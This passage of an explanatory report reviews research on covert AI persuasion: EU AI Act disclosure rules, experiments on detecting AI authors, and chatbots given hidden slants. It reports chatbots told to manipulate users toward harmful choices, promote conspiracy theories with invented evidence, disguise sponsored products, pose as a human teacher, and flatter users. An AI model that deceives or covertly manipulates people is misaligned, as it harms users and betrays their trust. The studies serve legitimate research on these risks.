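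The Act has a separate system for reporting serious incidents. These include deaths, serious harm to health or property, and breaches of EU rules that protect fundamental rights, according to the current text in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). Covert persuasion could conceivably fall under the last of these. But the company itself has to report, so it must first discover the harm and connect it to its product. Abreu Advogados' *Digital Omnibus Regulation on AI* describes the duty as it applies to providers of high-risk systems. Most of the rules for those systems don't take effect until December 2, 2027, or August 2, 2028, for systems built into regulated products.

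The manipulation ban in Article 5(1)(a) has applied since February 2, 2025. The AI Office and national authorities began enforcing the Act on August 2, 2026, and no case under the ban appears to have been published as of early October. The lack of cases after two months means little, since investigations can take far longer.

Chatbots in the EU must now also tell users that they are not human, as Verdict's *EC begins enforcement of AI Act transparency rules* reports. That rule addresses hidden sources, but a chatbot can comply with it without disclosing its aim.

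### What people do report

Complaints are most useful for detecting sudden changes. The total number is not very informative, but if it is fairly steady and then jumps the day after an update, the company has good reason to look at what it changed. A jump is more likely if the new behavior is crude enough to recognize from a single answer, and if it reaches many people at once so that they can compare their experiences in public.

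Each of those conditions held for ChatGPT's flattery in April 2025. A company that introduced the same flattery in small steps over a year might never see a jump, because each version would seem much like the one before.

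## Experiments that hide or reveal the machine author

The EU requires chatbots to disclose that they are not human. This rule can protect people from unwanted persuasion only if they couldn't already tell, and if knowing makes them harder to persuade. Researchers have tested both conditions and found that knowing mostly doesn't make people harder to persuade.

### Whether people can tell

In the best-known early test, Jakesch, Hancock and Naaman (2022, *Human heuristics for AI-generated language are flawed*) showed 4,600 people self-descriptions for job applications, dating sites and Airbnb host pages, and asked whether a person or a language model had written them. Participants were right 50 to 52% of the time, compared with the 50% expected from guessing. Their accuracy barely improved when they were paid for correct answers or told after each answer whether they had been right.

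Participants agreed with each other more often than chance would explain, so they weren't answering at random. They shared wrong ideas about how machines write. They took grammatical mistakes as a sign of AI, although texts with mistakes were more likely to be human-written. They also took mentions of family as a sign of a human writer, although AI and human texts mentioned family about equally often.

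The texts did contain usable clues. When a separate group of readers marked texts that seemed nonsensical or repetitive, those marks alone were enough to identify the author 58.8% of the time. Jakesch and colleagues then used software to select AI texts with the features that people associate with human writing. Participants judged 65.7% of these to be human-written, compared with 51.7% of the texts that people had written.

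Those language models predate ChatGPT. Zhao, Pansardi and colleagues ran a newer test in *Beyond pass or fail* (2026), in which more than 3,800 people read short stories about things like deception and irony. Each story came with two answers to a question about it, one from a person and one from an OpenAI model, and participants had to pick out either the AI's answer or the human's. The researchers scored them with d′ ("d-prime"), which measures how well a judge tells two things apart and is 0 for someone guessing.

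People asked to find the AI's answer had a d′ score of 1.36 when the model was GPT-4 and 0.77 when it was GPT-5. People asked to find the human's answer scored 1.10 and 0.27. A d′ of 0.77 means being right roughly two thirds of the time, and 0.27 means 55 to 58%. So people still did better than guessing, but the newer model was harder to spot. When GPT-5 did the judging, it scored about 2, which means being right nearly nine times in ten or better. A simple statistical model using features such as length, typos and punctuation separated GPT-5's answers from human ones with 92.5% accuracy, so the answers contained clues that people missed or misread.

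Being able to ask questions in a conversation doesn't reliably help people detect an AI. *Inverse Turing Bench* (Hager, Rathi and colleagues, 2026) analyzed 557 pairs of conversations from a Turing test run by Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen. In each round, a judge chatted with a person and an AI side by side for five minutes, then decided which was the person. The judges were right 54.6% of the time.

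The judges' accuracy depended heavily on the AI's system prompt. Some prompts told the model to act like an introverted, nerdy college student who was into internet culture. Judges were right only 39.9% of the time against those versions, compared with 68.5% against AIs without a persona. These judges knew that one of the two was a machine and their only task was to find it, whereas someone reading replies on a forum usually isn't looking for one.

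It isn't clear that experience helps people identify the author. Zhao and colleagues found that frequent chatbot users were better at recognizing GPT-5's answer but not the human's. Jones and Bergen found no consistent link between chatbot use and success. *LLM or Human?* (2026) describes a survey in which peer reviewers in human-computer interaction were not significantly better than chance at telling who had written research abstracts.

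Software is now much better than people at detecting AI-written text. In *Frontier models need only one text to unmask its human or AI author*, Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues (2026) gave current chatbots one document at a time and asked who wrote it. Google's Gemini 4 Carbon caught 97% of fully AI-written texts and wrongly flagged one of 9,687 English texts by people. One of the researchers works for Pangram, which sells an AI detector, but the finding hardly favors the company, since general-purpose models matched its product and some cost far less to run.

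The documents averaged about 750 words, much longer than a typical forum comment. Chatbots did less well on text that an AI wrote or polished from a person's ideas, and even the best chatbot caught only about 80% of it. Still, a reader who suspects that a long post is AI-written can now paste it into a chatbot and get a fairly good answer, though it is harder to suspect the post in the first place.

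### The same message under different labels

Researchers can test directly whether knowing a message's author matters by giving everyone the same text and varying only what they believe about who wrote it. Gallegos, Shani and colleagues did this with 1,601 Americans in *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects* (2025, published in PNAS Nexus in 2026). Each participant read a message by GPT-4o in favor of one of four policies, such as letting colleges pay student athletes. The researchers told some participants that an expert AI model had written it, told others that a human policy expert had, and told the rest nothing about the author.

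Average support for the policies rose by 9.74 points on a scale from 0 to 100. This is only a before-and-after comparison, but the researchers assigned the labels at random, so differences between the label groups are better evidence. The table gives these differences with 95% confidence intervals, the ranges of values reasonably compatible with the data.

| Comparison | Difference in shift (points) | 95% confidence interval |
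|---|---|---|
| AI label minus no label | 0.11 | −1.73 to 1.96 |
| AI label minus human label | −1.04 | −2.89 to 0.80 |
| AI label minus human label, leaving out people who didn't believe their label | −1.82 | −3.74 to 0.10 |

None of these differences is statistically significant. In the AI-label group, 94.6% of people believed the label, as did 89.3% in the human-label group. In the group without a label, 39% thought a person had written the message, 31% thought an AI had, and the rest were unsure.

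That last group matters for reading the first row of the table. Since 31% of people would have guessed AI anyway, the label changed what only about 64% of people believed (94.6% − 31%). If labels work only by changing that belief, the largest loss of persuasion compatible with the data, per person whose belief changed, is

1.73 ÷ 0.64 ≈ 2.7 points,

or a little over a quarter of the average shift. So a modest penalty for AI authorship is possible, but a message that depended mainly on readers not knowing its source would have lost far more.

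The third row suggests a small penalty for the AI label compared with the human expert label. This evidence is weaker than it looks, because the row excludes 74 people from the human-label group but only 29 from the AI-label group, so the remaining groups may not be comparable. Older participants responded less well to the AI label than to the human one, by an estimated 3.1 points.

Gallegos and colleagues chose policies because few people have firm views on them, and instructed GPT-4o to argue from evidence and expert endorsement. They suggest that an AI label might weaken a message more if it relied on vivid personal stories. This seems right, since readers can weigh a statistic without trusting whoever quotes it, but have little reason to be persuaded by a personal story that nobody lived through.

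Some studies find that people dislike AI authorship. *Persuasion with Large Language Models* (2024), a review of the field, describes one in which people rated arguments labeled as AI-written less persuasive than identical arguments labeled as human-written. In another, people liked vaccine messages less when the messages were labeled as AI-written. But these studies measured people's opinions of the messages. How persuasive people think a message is doesn't reliably predict how much it changes minds, so a reader can rate an AI's argument lower and still move toward its conclusion.

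### Arguing with a supposed machine

*From People to Prompts* (Tomaino, 2026) describes experiments in which participants discussed a matter of opinion, such as whether it is better to exercise in the morning or the evening. The researchers told some participants that they were talking to a chatbot and others that they were talking to another participant. In both cases, a language model wrote the replies, under instructions to push people toward the opposite of their initial view.

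People argued less with the supposed chatbot, and it persuaded them more. Tomaino's explanation is that people see little point in trying to persuade a machine. In pilot studies, people rated AI as harder to persuade than humans, and many said that an AI can't really hold an opinion or that its position is hard-coded. People usually defend their view when they disagree with another person, which helps them keep it, but they are less likely to defend it against a chatbot.

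In these experiments, posing as a human made the AI less persuasive. An operator who wanted only to change people's minds would have done better to disclose the AI but not its instructions. Tomaino's summary doesn't give the size of the difference. Few people care deeply about when to exercise, so the result may not hold for a topic like abortion, where people with strong views may argue with a human or an AI alike.

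*AI Writes Persuasive Political Messages. Could They Change Your Mind?*, from Stanford Graduate School of Business, reports that the researcher Tormala found people can be more willing to engage with arguments against their own beliefs when an AI presents them.

### A chatbot called Nicole

*A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose*, by Zhongren Chen and colleagues, reports an experiment that tested a false human identity on a divisive political question, with the aim of comparing chatbots with ordinary campaigning, including on cost. In December 2024, the researchers randomly assigned 5,198 people to four groups. One group watched an unrelated video, and another watched a three-minute video of a real teacher explaining why he thought undocumented immigrants should pay the lower, in-state rate of college tuition. The other two groups chatted about the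 policy with Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet. It introduced itself to one group as Claude, an AI assistant, and to the other as Nicole, a teacher in El Paso. For the second group, the researchers told it to refer to itself only as Nicole.

The main outcome was the average answer to three five-point questions about immigrants and college costs. The table shows how far each treatment moved this average compared with the unrelated video, with results for the two chatbots combined.

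| | Immediately | After five weeks |
|---|---|---|
| Either chatbot | 0.363 | 0.206 |
| Video of the teacher | 0.349 | 0.196 |

More than half of the effect remained after five weeks among the 3,412 people who came back. The chatbots and the video did about equally well. That comparison is dated, since *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (2026) found that newer models outperformed campaign advertisements.

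Nicole and the openly artificial Claude also did about equally well. The difference between them was 0.00 points immediately and 0.018 after five weeks, with standard errors of 0.033 and 0.038. The 95% confidence interval for the immediate result rules out a gain from the human identity of more than about 0.065 points, less than a fifth of the chatbots' total effect. The later result is much less conclusive, since it allows a gain of up to about 0.09 points, compared with a total effect of 0.2.

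But many participants may not have believed that Nicole was human. The paper doesn't report asking them. In the appendix, her opening line begins with "AI Assistant:". If participants saw that label, it would have revealed that she was an AI, but it may only be part of how the researchers wrote out the prompt. Hedrih (2026), in *Are AI chatbots a threat to democracy?*, a news report on the published version, lists as a limitation that participants knew they were dealing with an AI as part of a study. If most of the Nicole group knew or guessed this, the experiment compared two chatbots that people recognized as chatbots, so it provides little evidence about the effect of hiding the source.

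The experiment also doesn't quite fit with Tomaino's. The median participant typed 92 words to Nicole and 104 to Claude, but if people argue harder with a human, they should have typed more to Nicole. Word counts are a crude measure of arguing, since people can type a great deal while agreeing. The result might mean that people argue about immigration with anyone, or that they realized Nicole wasn't human.

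### What hiding the source adds

The study by Gallegos and colleagues is the strongest evidence here because it checked what people believed. Its results make it unlikely that AI-written arguments of this kind work mainly because readers mistake them for human ones. Tomaino's results point further in the same direction, and Chen and colleagues' results at least don't contradict this. The simplest explanation is that people respond to the reasons and evidence they are given, much as they would if a person had supplied them.

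This inference covers people whom researchers paid to read a message or hold a conversation. Outside an experiment, hiding the source can also help a message reach people. Forum moderators may delete a comment that they know a bot wrote, and users may scroll past it. A label could therefore greatly reduce the number of people who read a message to the end, even if it has no effect on those who do.

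The number of accounts also matters. If fifty accounts support a policy, a reader may reasonably conclude that it is popular, which is a reason to take it seriously. But the reader has learned nothing about public opinion if one operator runs them all, however good the arguments are. None of these experiments tested the effect of seeing many accounts agree, because each participant dealt with a single message or partner.

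A false identity can also supply part of the argument. A teacher's opinion on tuition adds little to reasons that anyone can assess, but a nurse's account of her ward is evidence only if she exists. AI accounts in the University of Zurich's Reddit experiment claimed invented identities like the nurse's, and the test with Nicole is too weak to show that such claims make no difference.

An AI might also impersonate someone the target knows. Wellyanto, Isa and colleagues (2026), in *Who are you?*, built a chatbot from ten years of one researcher's private messages and tested it on 20 of that person's friends and colleagues. When the chatbot competed against a friend who was also impersonating the researcher, judges picked the chatbot in 7 of 10 rounds. When it competed against the real researcher, they picked the researcher in 13 of 20. Both results are compatible with guessing, and there were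 too few rounds to estimate how often such an imitation would succeed. The chatbot did not try to persuade anyone, but a friend's recommendation carries more weight than a stranger's, so a persuader has more to gain from faking one.

Hiding the source can wrong people even if it doesn't change what they end up believing. Tomaino's participants argued harder with a supposed human because they thought they might change that person's mind. There was no such person, and they might fairly object to having put in effort under that false belief. A duty to disclose the machine is easier to defend on these grounds than as a way to protect people from persuasion.

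## Experiments in which a chatbot's aim is hidden

Researchers have given people an AI writing assistant or chatbot with a hidden slant, then checked whether their opinions or choices changed. The slant usually had an effect, and many people didn't report noticing it. These experiments measure the size of the effect much better than they measure who noticed the slant.

### A writing assistant with an opinion

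Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues (2023) ran the first large experiment of this kind, reported in *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views*. They asked 1,506 Americans to write at least five sentences in reply to a Reddit-style post about whether social media is good for society. About a third wrote unaided. The rest had an assistant, built on OpenAI's GPT-3, that suggested how to continue whenever they paused. These participants could accept its words one at a time or ignore them.

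The researchers gave the assistant a hidden instruction to explain either why social media is good for society or why it is bad. They repeated it just before the writer's latest sentence, because the model otherwise tended to go along with a writer who argued strongly for the other side.

People whose assistant made suggestions in favor of social media were about twice as likely as unaided writers to argue that it is good, and people whose assistant made suggestions against it were about twice as likely to argue that it is bad. Some of this effect came from convenience, since accepting suggestions is a quick way to finish a paid task. But participants wrote 63% of their sentences without help, and posts that people spent four to six minutes writing were still slanted.

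Their opinions also shifted, though less than their writing. In a survey after the task, 45% of people with the favorable assistant said social media was good for society, compared with 35% of unaided writers, a shift of 0.22 standard deviations. The critical assistant moved people 0.19 standard deviations the other way. Because the two assistants moved opinions in opposite directions, the difference between them must come from their slant and not from the use of an assistant.

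Jakesch and colleagues asked people who had used an assistant whether its suggestions were "balanced and reasonable". Only 10% disagreed when the assistant supported their view, and 30% disagreed when it opposed their view. Most also didn't think the assistant had affected their argument. About 34% said it had when it supported their view, compared with about 20% when it opposed their view.

To sort people this way, the researchers needed to know their earlier opinions. They asked about these only after the task, so that people wouldn't feel committed to an answer while writing. Random assignment should have made the groups' real earlier opinions the same on average, but the opinions they remembered differed by 0.14 SD.

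This looks like the memory error in the experiments on spanking, where students remembered their old belief as closer to their new one than it had been. Current opinions had moved by about 0.2 SD, so if both figures compare the same groups, most of the change also appeared in people's memory of what they used to think. The assistant may therefore have persuaded some of the people whom the researchers counted as having agreed with it from the start.

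*The AI's Poker Face* cites later research that also found biased writing assistants changing attitudes without users' awareness.

### Slanted political advice

Writing assistants may be unusually effective at influencing people because they put words into people's own text. Fisher, Feng and colleagues (2024) tested ordinary conversation instead in *Biased LLMs can Influence Political Decision-Making*. They gave 299 Americans, half Democrats and half Republicans, a version of GPT-3.5 with a hidden instruction. It told the chatbot to respond as a "radical left US Democrat", a "radical right US Republican" or a neutral citizen, and to avoid words that would reveal this.

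In one task, participants used the chatbot to learn about obscure political topics, such as covenant marriage, which is harder to end than ordinary marriage. Democrats who used the conservative chatbot came to support conservative positions more than Democrats who used the neutral one, and Republicans who used the liberal chatbot came to support them less.

In another task, participants played a mayor dividing spare money among education, welfare, public safety and services for veterans. They proposed a split, discussed it with the chatbot and then made a final decision. Democrats who talked to the conservative chatbot cut education's share by an average of 5.7 percentage points and raised the share for veterans by 5.5. Republicans who talked to the liberal chatbot cut public safety's share by an average of 6.6 points and raised education's by 5.0. Each of these changes differed significantly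 from the change that people of the same party made after talking to the neutral chatbot.

Afterwards, 54% of the people who used a slanted chatbot said it was likely or definitely biased. Fisher and colleagues found no significant difference in how much the chatbot influenced people who noticed the bias and people who didn't.

This is only weak evidence that noticing a slant offers no protection. Only 188 people had a slanted chatbot, and splitting them by party, direction of slant and whether they noticed it leaves an average of about 23 people in each of eight groups, too few to detect anything but a large difference.

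Who noticed the slant was also not random. Some conversations may have been more heavily slanted than others, which would make them both more persuasive and easier to see through. In that case, people who noticed might shift as far as everyone else even if noticing helped them resist. Researchers can avoid this problem by warning a randomly chosen half of participants in advance.

Fisher and colleagues also used GPT-4 to label the persuasion techniques in the budget conversations and found no significant difference between the slanted chatbots and the neutral one. All of them appealed to values and authority and repeated themselves. The chatbots differed in what they emphasized. The conservative one talked about citizens' safety and veterans' sacrifices, and the liberal one about fairness and support for vulnerable people. A statement that public safety matters contains no false claim or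 obvious trick for a participant to notice.

### Slant that nobody requested

The neutral chatbot also shifted both Democrats and Republicans toward the liberal position on topics that liberals usually support, such as the Lacey Act of 1900, a US wildlife protection law. The liberal chatbot had no detectable additional effect. Fisher and colleagues suggest that people have no firm party line to follow on issues this obscure. Most people may also find a law against wildlife trafficking sensible once they learn what it does, in which case the shift doesn't show that the chatbot was biased.

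In *The AI's Poker Face*, participants in the UK talked aloud with GPT-4o for about ten minutes about whether feminism has gone too far or not far enough, a topic they already had views about. The chatbot moved their opinions in a pro-feminist direction even when it was given no side to push. The researchers also told some versions of the model to hold a position, without telling them to persuade anyone. The version with the pro-feminist position moved people further than the version with the opposite one.

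Both results would make sense if GPT-4o leans toward feminism and argues more effectively in the direction it leans. But these participants may have found the pro-feminist arguments more convincing whoever made them. The experiment can't separate these explanations because it used one model and one topic.

Nearly all the conversations contained some sycophancy, such as praising the user's insight or softening disagreement until it had no force. The sycophancy wasn't associated with how far people's opinions moved, but it did affect how they experienced the conversation. How pleasant people found a conversation may therefore be a poor guide to how much it influenced them.

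### Chatbots with instructions to work against the user

The slanted chatbots described so far argued for political positions that a reasonable person might hold. In *Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation*, Sabour, Liu and colleagues (2025) gave chatbots goals that were bad for the user. They presented 233 people with hypothetical decisions about either purchases or emotional problems, such as a conflict with someone. Each decision had one good option and three harmful ones. In the emotional scenarios, the harmful options were forms of avoidance, venting and self-blame.

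Participants rated the options, talked to a chatbot and rated them again. One chatbot tried to help the user. Another had a hidden incentive to promote a harmful option. A third had the same kind of incentive plus a list of manipulation tactics from psychology, such as guilt trips and false urgency.

In the emotional scenarios, people switched to a harmful option in about 42% of cases with either manipulative chatbot and 13% with the helpful one. In the financial scenarios, they did so in about 60% of cases with either manipulative chatbot. The paper gives two figures for the helpful chatbot in those scenarios, 28.3% and 35.8%, but both are well below 60%.

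Giving the chatbot a list of tactics didn't make it detectably better at getting people to switch, but it may have made its hidden motive easier to notice. Although Sabour and colleagues didn't ask about hidden motives, some participants mentioned them in their feedback. In the financial scenarios, 28.9% did so when the chatbot had the list, 13.2% when it had only the incentive, and none with the helpful chatbot. These percentages fit groups of 38 people, which would mean 11 people mentioned hidden motives with the list and 5 with only the incentive. In the emotional scenarios, the figures were 9.7%, 8.1% and 2.5%, and the differences were too small to be statistically significant in groups of this size. At least three quarters of the people in every group called their chatbot helpful.

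Participants in that experiment had nothing to lose, and people may be less careful with imaginary money. Google DeepMind used real incentives in a much larger test of its own model, Gemini 3 Pro. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026) describes nine experiments on public policies, investments and health supplements, with 10,101 people in the UK, the US and India.

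The model had a covert goal, such as getting people to put more money into the riskier of two funds. Some participants got a version that was told to use manipulative tactics. Others got a version that had the goal without those instructions and was told not to deceive anyone. A control group used no AI and instead read cards that argued for one side. Participants could then act on their opinions with what they believed was real money, for example by investing a bonus or giving some of it to a campaign group that the researchers had invented.

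On policies and investments, both versions of Gemini changed more people's beliefs than the cards did. They also got more people to risk their bonus in the investment experiments. Results on health were much weaker, and there the version without manipulative instructions was worse than the cards at strengthening people's existing preferences.

The cards were also one-sided, so these comparisons measure how much a slanted conversation adds to slanted reading material. The hidden goal's total effect could be larger. The paper's main text doesn't report how many people realized the model had a hidden goal.

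In the policy conversations, 30.3% of replies contained at least one manipulative tactic when the model had instructions to use such tactics, compared with 8.8% when it had only the goal. Yet the two versions were about equally persuasive. Appeals to fear and guilt were associated with less belief change, but the model may have used them when someone was already resisting, so this doesn't prove that they backfire.

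Akbulut et al. and Sabour et al. reached much the same result with different models and tasks. Giving the chatbot a goal accounted for most of its influence, and telling it to manipulate usually added little. A company that removed every guilt trip and false deadline from its chatbot's replies might leave most of the influence in place. The remaining influence would also be harder to notice, if the small difference in the financial scenarios is real.

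### A chatbot that promotes conspiracy theories

A chatbot's hidden aim can also be to make someone believe something false. In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) asked 3,996 Americans to name a conspiracy theory they were unsure about. Each participant then discussed the theory with a chatbot that the researchers had instructed either to promote or to debunk it. Participants could see which side the chatbot took, but they didn't know that the researchers had told it to take that side or, in most of the experiments, had allowed it to lie.

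One participant was unsure whether the government spreads "chemtrails" from aircraft to control people's behavior, and rated the idea 49 out of 100. The chatbot agreed with the theory and supplied invented evidence, and the participant then rated the idea 99.

The table shows the average change in belief, in points on that scale.

| Model | Told to promote the theory | Told to debunk it |
|---|---|---|
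| GPT-4o with its safeguards removed | +13.6 | −12.1 |
| Standard GPT-4o | +11.9 | −12.9 |
| Standard GPT-4o, told to use only accurate arguments | +4.6 | −11.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | +23.2 | −17.1 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | +16.1 | −25.3 |
| Grok 4 | +20.9 | −18.5 |

The first promotion effect is 1.19 SD, much larger than the writing assistant's 0.2 SD. Costello and colleagues recruited only people who were unsure, so their starting answers varied little (a spread of about 11 points), which makes the effect larger when expressed in SDs. Unsure people may also be easier to persuade than people with settled views.

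In the two experiments with GPT-4o that didn't require accuracy, people rated the chatbot that promoted conspiracies more favorably than the one that debunked them. They said it gave them more new information (6.15 versus 5.14 on a ten-point scale in the first experiment), argued better and was more collaborative. Costello and colleagues suggest this is partly because people had picked theories they found somewhat believable, so the debunker had to contradict them.

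However, when the researchers pooled all four experiments and kept only conversations in which the chatbot followed its instructions, overall ratings were 0.23 SD higher for the debunking chatbot, so the preference for the conspiracy promoter may not hold across models.

People rated the two GPT-4o chatbots about equally biased. With the standard model, 22.8% of the promoter's factual claims were false, compared with 4.5% of the debunker's, so the bias ratings didn't reflect how often each chatbot's claims were false. Participants may still have noticed the slant. Both chatbots argued for one side, so it would have been accurate to rate them equally one-sided.

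The damage was easy to undo in the experiment. After the conversation, a second chatbot told people they had been misled and rebutted the false claims. With the first model, belief fell by 19.2 points, to 5.8 points below its starting level. The chemtrails participant's belief fell from 99 to 10. But this correction came immediately and addressed the claims the person had just read. Someone misled by a chatbot at home would have to find out some other way, perhaps months later.

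Telling GPT-4o to use only accurate arguments cut the promotion effect by roughly two thirds and left debunking about as effective as before. In about 15% of conversations, the model didn't really argue for the theory, and often ended up arguing against it as it went through the facts. When it did argue for the theory, it had 64% of the standard model's effect because it chose facts that were true but misleading. An accuracy rule therefore helps, but a chatbot can still mislead people by leaving things out.

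An operator who wants to mislead people also has no reason to add such a rule, so the protection has to come from the developer. Such protection is possible. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 argued for the theory in only about a fifth of the conversations where the researchers told it to, and belief in the theory fell by 14 points on average.

People were also more cautious in public than in private. In the last experiment, participants wrote a mock social media post before and after the conversation and said how likely they would be to share it. Debunking cut the proportion of people willing to post in favor of the theory by 23.9 percentage points. Promotion raised it by at most 8.8 points with any model, and none of the increases was statistically significant.

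### What awareness questions measure

Asking people whether they noticed a slant can change their answer, because the question suggests there was one. A person who suspected nothing may look back over the conversation and decide that it did seem one-sided. When Fisher and colleagues asked directly, 54% of people reported a slant, compared with between 8% and 29% when Sabour and colleagues waited for people to bring it up.

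Those experiments differ in other ways, so the gap doesn't measure how much suspicion the question created. Waiting for people to mention a slant can instead miss those who noticed it but didn't think it worth writing down.

People also report bias when the chatbot isn't promoting anything, as about 11% of shoppers did in the ebook experiment by Salvi and colleagues. Tables in the paper by Fisher and colleagues sort participants by whether they judged their chatbot correctly, and imply that about 17 of the 111 people with the neutral chatbot called it biased. That is 15%. If a similar share would have said the same about any chatbot, the slant itself accounts for about

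54 − 15 = 39 percentage points.

Even this calculation depends on the neutral chatbot having no slant, but that chatbot moved people toward liberal positions on some topics. Some of the 17 may therefore have noticed a real, unintended slant. Jakesch and colleagues asked only people who had used a slanted assistant, so there is no similar baseline to subtract from their figures.

People are also more likely to see bias in views they disagree with, so asking them whether a chatbot was biased partly measures disagreement. In *Effects of Personality- and Opinion-Alignment in Human-AI Interaction* (Eder, Lechner and Jakesch, 2026), 1,000 people discussed a topic, such as whether space exploration is worth the money, with a version of GPT-5 that took one side. They rated the chatbot as more trustworthy and competent when it shared their opinion. In the writing experiment, 10% of people who agreed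 with the assistant called its suggestions unbalanced, compared with 30% of those who disagreed.

This matters because people who are persuaded come to share the chatbot's view, which gives them less reason to call it biased. If two people start out opposed to its position and have the same suspicions halfway through, but only one is persuaded, their answers at the end may differ. Researchers who compare those answers could conclude that noticing the slant protected the unpersuaded person, when that person reported a slant because the persuasion had failed.

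## Experiments with undisclosed advertising in chatbots

People who call a political chatbot biased may have noticed its slant, or they may only disagree with it. Advertising experiments can distinguish between these two explanations. If researchers randomly choose which products a chatbot promotes, participants have no particular reason to object to those products. The researchers can also ask anyone who reports bias to name the promoted products, then check the answer.

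### Choosing an ebook

In their ebook experiment, Salvi and colleagues recruited Americans who read ebooks at least one or two days a week and asked them to pick a book, which participants expected to receive afterwards. The catalog held 5,495 titles from readers' lists of the best books of the 2010s and 2020s. Software randomly chose a fifth of the books shown to each person to be sponsored, so the sponsored books were on average no better or worse than the rest.

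Four groups, each of about 400 people, knew nothing about the sponsorship. One group used an ordinary search page, which showed ten results at a time with two sponsored books at the top. A second group told a chatbot what they wanted to read. The chatbot showed five books per search, with the sponsored one first, and gave each book its normal catalog description.

For the third group, the chatbot wrote the descriptions itself. It was told to make the sponsored book sound much more attractive than the others and never to reveal that it was doing so. The fourth group's chatbot had the same goal but was also told to avoid raising suspicion, for example by giving all five books descriptions of similar length. Each person talked to one of five leading models, chosen at random: OpenAI's GPT-5.2, Google's Gemini 3 Pro, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5, and two Chinese models, Qwen3 235B and DeepSeek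 v3.2.

| Version | Chose a sponsored book | Reported bias | Accuracy of those who reported bias | Average score of the whole group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Search page | 22.4% | 11.7% | 24.4% | 2.9% |
| Chat, placement only | 26.8% | 10.7% | 37.6% | 3.6% |
| Chat, persuasion | 61.2% | 22.3% | 80.1% | 17.9% |
| Chat, subtle persuasion | 40.7% | 14.6% | 68.0% | 9.5% |

Someone choosing at random would pick a sponsored book 20% of the time. Moving from a search page to a chat made little difference by itself, since the gap of 4.4 percentage points between the first two groups could easily be chance. The instruction to persuade added 34.4 points to the placement-only chat, and the subtle version added 13.8. (The subtle group took part about two weeks after the other three, so that comparison isn't strictly randomized.)

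With the persuasive instructions, the share of participants who chose a sponsored book ranged from 47.6% for GPT-5.2 to 67.9% for Claude Opus 4.5. These differences weren't statistically significant after correcting for multiple comparisons, but with only about 80 people per model, the experiment could have missed a real difference. The instructions told the models that participants had agreed to be deceived. Without that assurance, a model might be less likely to hide the promotion, although a dishonest retailer could put the same sentence in its system prompt.

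The chatbots mostly treated the books unequally and rarely told outright lies about them. In the persuasion version, descriptions of sponsored books were 67 words longer on average and almost always used superlatives or emotional language. The other books often got a warning, such as that the pacing was slow, or a bland sentence that gave no reason to read them. People chose sponsored books more often in conversations where the chatbot disparaged or undersold the others more. Because the chatbot controlled when each tactic was used, this doesn't prove that the tactic caused the choice.

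In the subtle version, the gap in length shrank to 29 words and flat descriptions of the other books became much less common, which probably explains much of why it persuaded fewer people. Even the blunt version was hard to spot, perhaps because a shopper can see that one description is enthusiastic but doesn't know how the chatbot would have described the other four books if nobody had told it to sell the first.

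### Who noticed the promotion

After people had chosen, Salvi and colleagues asked whether they had noticed any bias in the recommendations. Anyone who said yes then saw a list of every book the system had recommended to them and marked the ones it seemed to favor. Multiplying the share who reported bias by their accuracy gives the group's average score:

persuasion: 0.223 × 0.801 ≈ 18%

subtle persuasion: 0.146 × 0.680 ≈ 10%

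The paper's own figure for the subtle version is 9.5%, slightly lower than the result of this multiplication, probably because the researchers averaged each figure separately over the five models.

People who reported no bias scored zero, and everyone else scored the percentage of the books they marked that were actually sponsored. For example, a person who marked two books and got one right scored 50%. So 18% isn't quite the share of people who identified the promotion. It also includes lucky guesses, and it doesn't penalize anyone for missing other sponsored books.

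More than one in ten people reported bias even on the search page and in the placement-only chat. Both versions put sponsored books first, so these reports weren't all false alarms. But people on the search page were right about only 24.4% of the books they marked, close to the 20% expected from guessing. The figure was 37.6% in the placement-only chat, so a few people there may have noticed the order, but that figure comes from only 43 people.

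A rough correction for guessing is to suppose that everyone who reported bias either knew and marked only sponsored books, or guessed and was right 20% of the time. For the persuasion version, the share of them who knew would then be

(0.801 − 0.2) ÷ 0.8 ≈ 75%,

which is about 17% of the whole group. The same sum gives about 9% for the subtle version, 2% for the placement-only chat and less than 1% for the search page. The share who reported bias was not significantly higher with the subtle version than with the placement-only chat, but many more of those people seem to have known what they had seen.

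None of this shows whether the people who noticed were also the people whose choice changed. In the persuasion group, the instruction to persuade must have changed the choices of at least 34.4% of people, taking the estimate at face value. Even if everyone who reported bias was among them, that leaves

34.4 − 22.3 = 12.1%

of the group who picked a sponsored book because of the persuasion and reported nothing. For the subtle version the same subtraction gives a negative number (13.8 − 14.6), so the figures alone can't rule out that everyone it moved had noticed.

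If people whose choice changed were as likely to report bias as everyone else, the persuasion version changed the choices of about 27% of its group without their reporting bias, and the subtle version about 12%. The persuasion version, though blunter, would then have steered more people undetected, because it changed many more people's choices overall.

People enjoyed the persuasive chatbot as much as the placement-only one. Both averaged 4.16 out of 5 for overall experience, compared with 3.85 for the search page.

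### After people learned which books were sponsored

Before the researchers revealed anything, participants could swap their book for a dollar. Between 30% and 39% kept the book, with no significant difference between versions. Salvi and colleagues take this as a sign that the chatbots had really convinced participants, because people who had merely given in would have been more willing to take the money.

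The comparison suggests that persuaded people valued their books about as much as others did, but those valuations were generally low. In every group, most people preferred a dollar to a book, even though the average price in the catalog was $7.40.

When the researchers named the sponsored books and offered the swap again, the share of people keeping their book fell by about five percentage points in the persuasion groups. The drop looked small partly because most people had already given up their book. Of the roughly 152 people in the persuasion group who had kept theirs, 26 now took the dollar, or about one in six. The rate was similar in the subtle persuasion group. In the search page group, 10 of about 133 took it, or one in thirteen.

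Some of the people who kept their book had chosen one that wasn't sponsored, so they learned nothing that would make them want to give it up. Among people who had picked a sponsored book, the share who gave it up was therefore probably higher than one in six.

### Ads that look like sources

In *GenAI Advertising*, Tang, Sun and colleagues (2024) studied ads shown while people were using a chatbot for ordinary tasks rather than shopping. The 179 participants believed they were assessing a chatbot's personality. They used either the older GPT-3.5 or GPT-4o for tasks such as writing a story, planning meals or drafting a cover letter.

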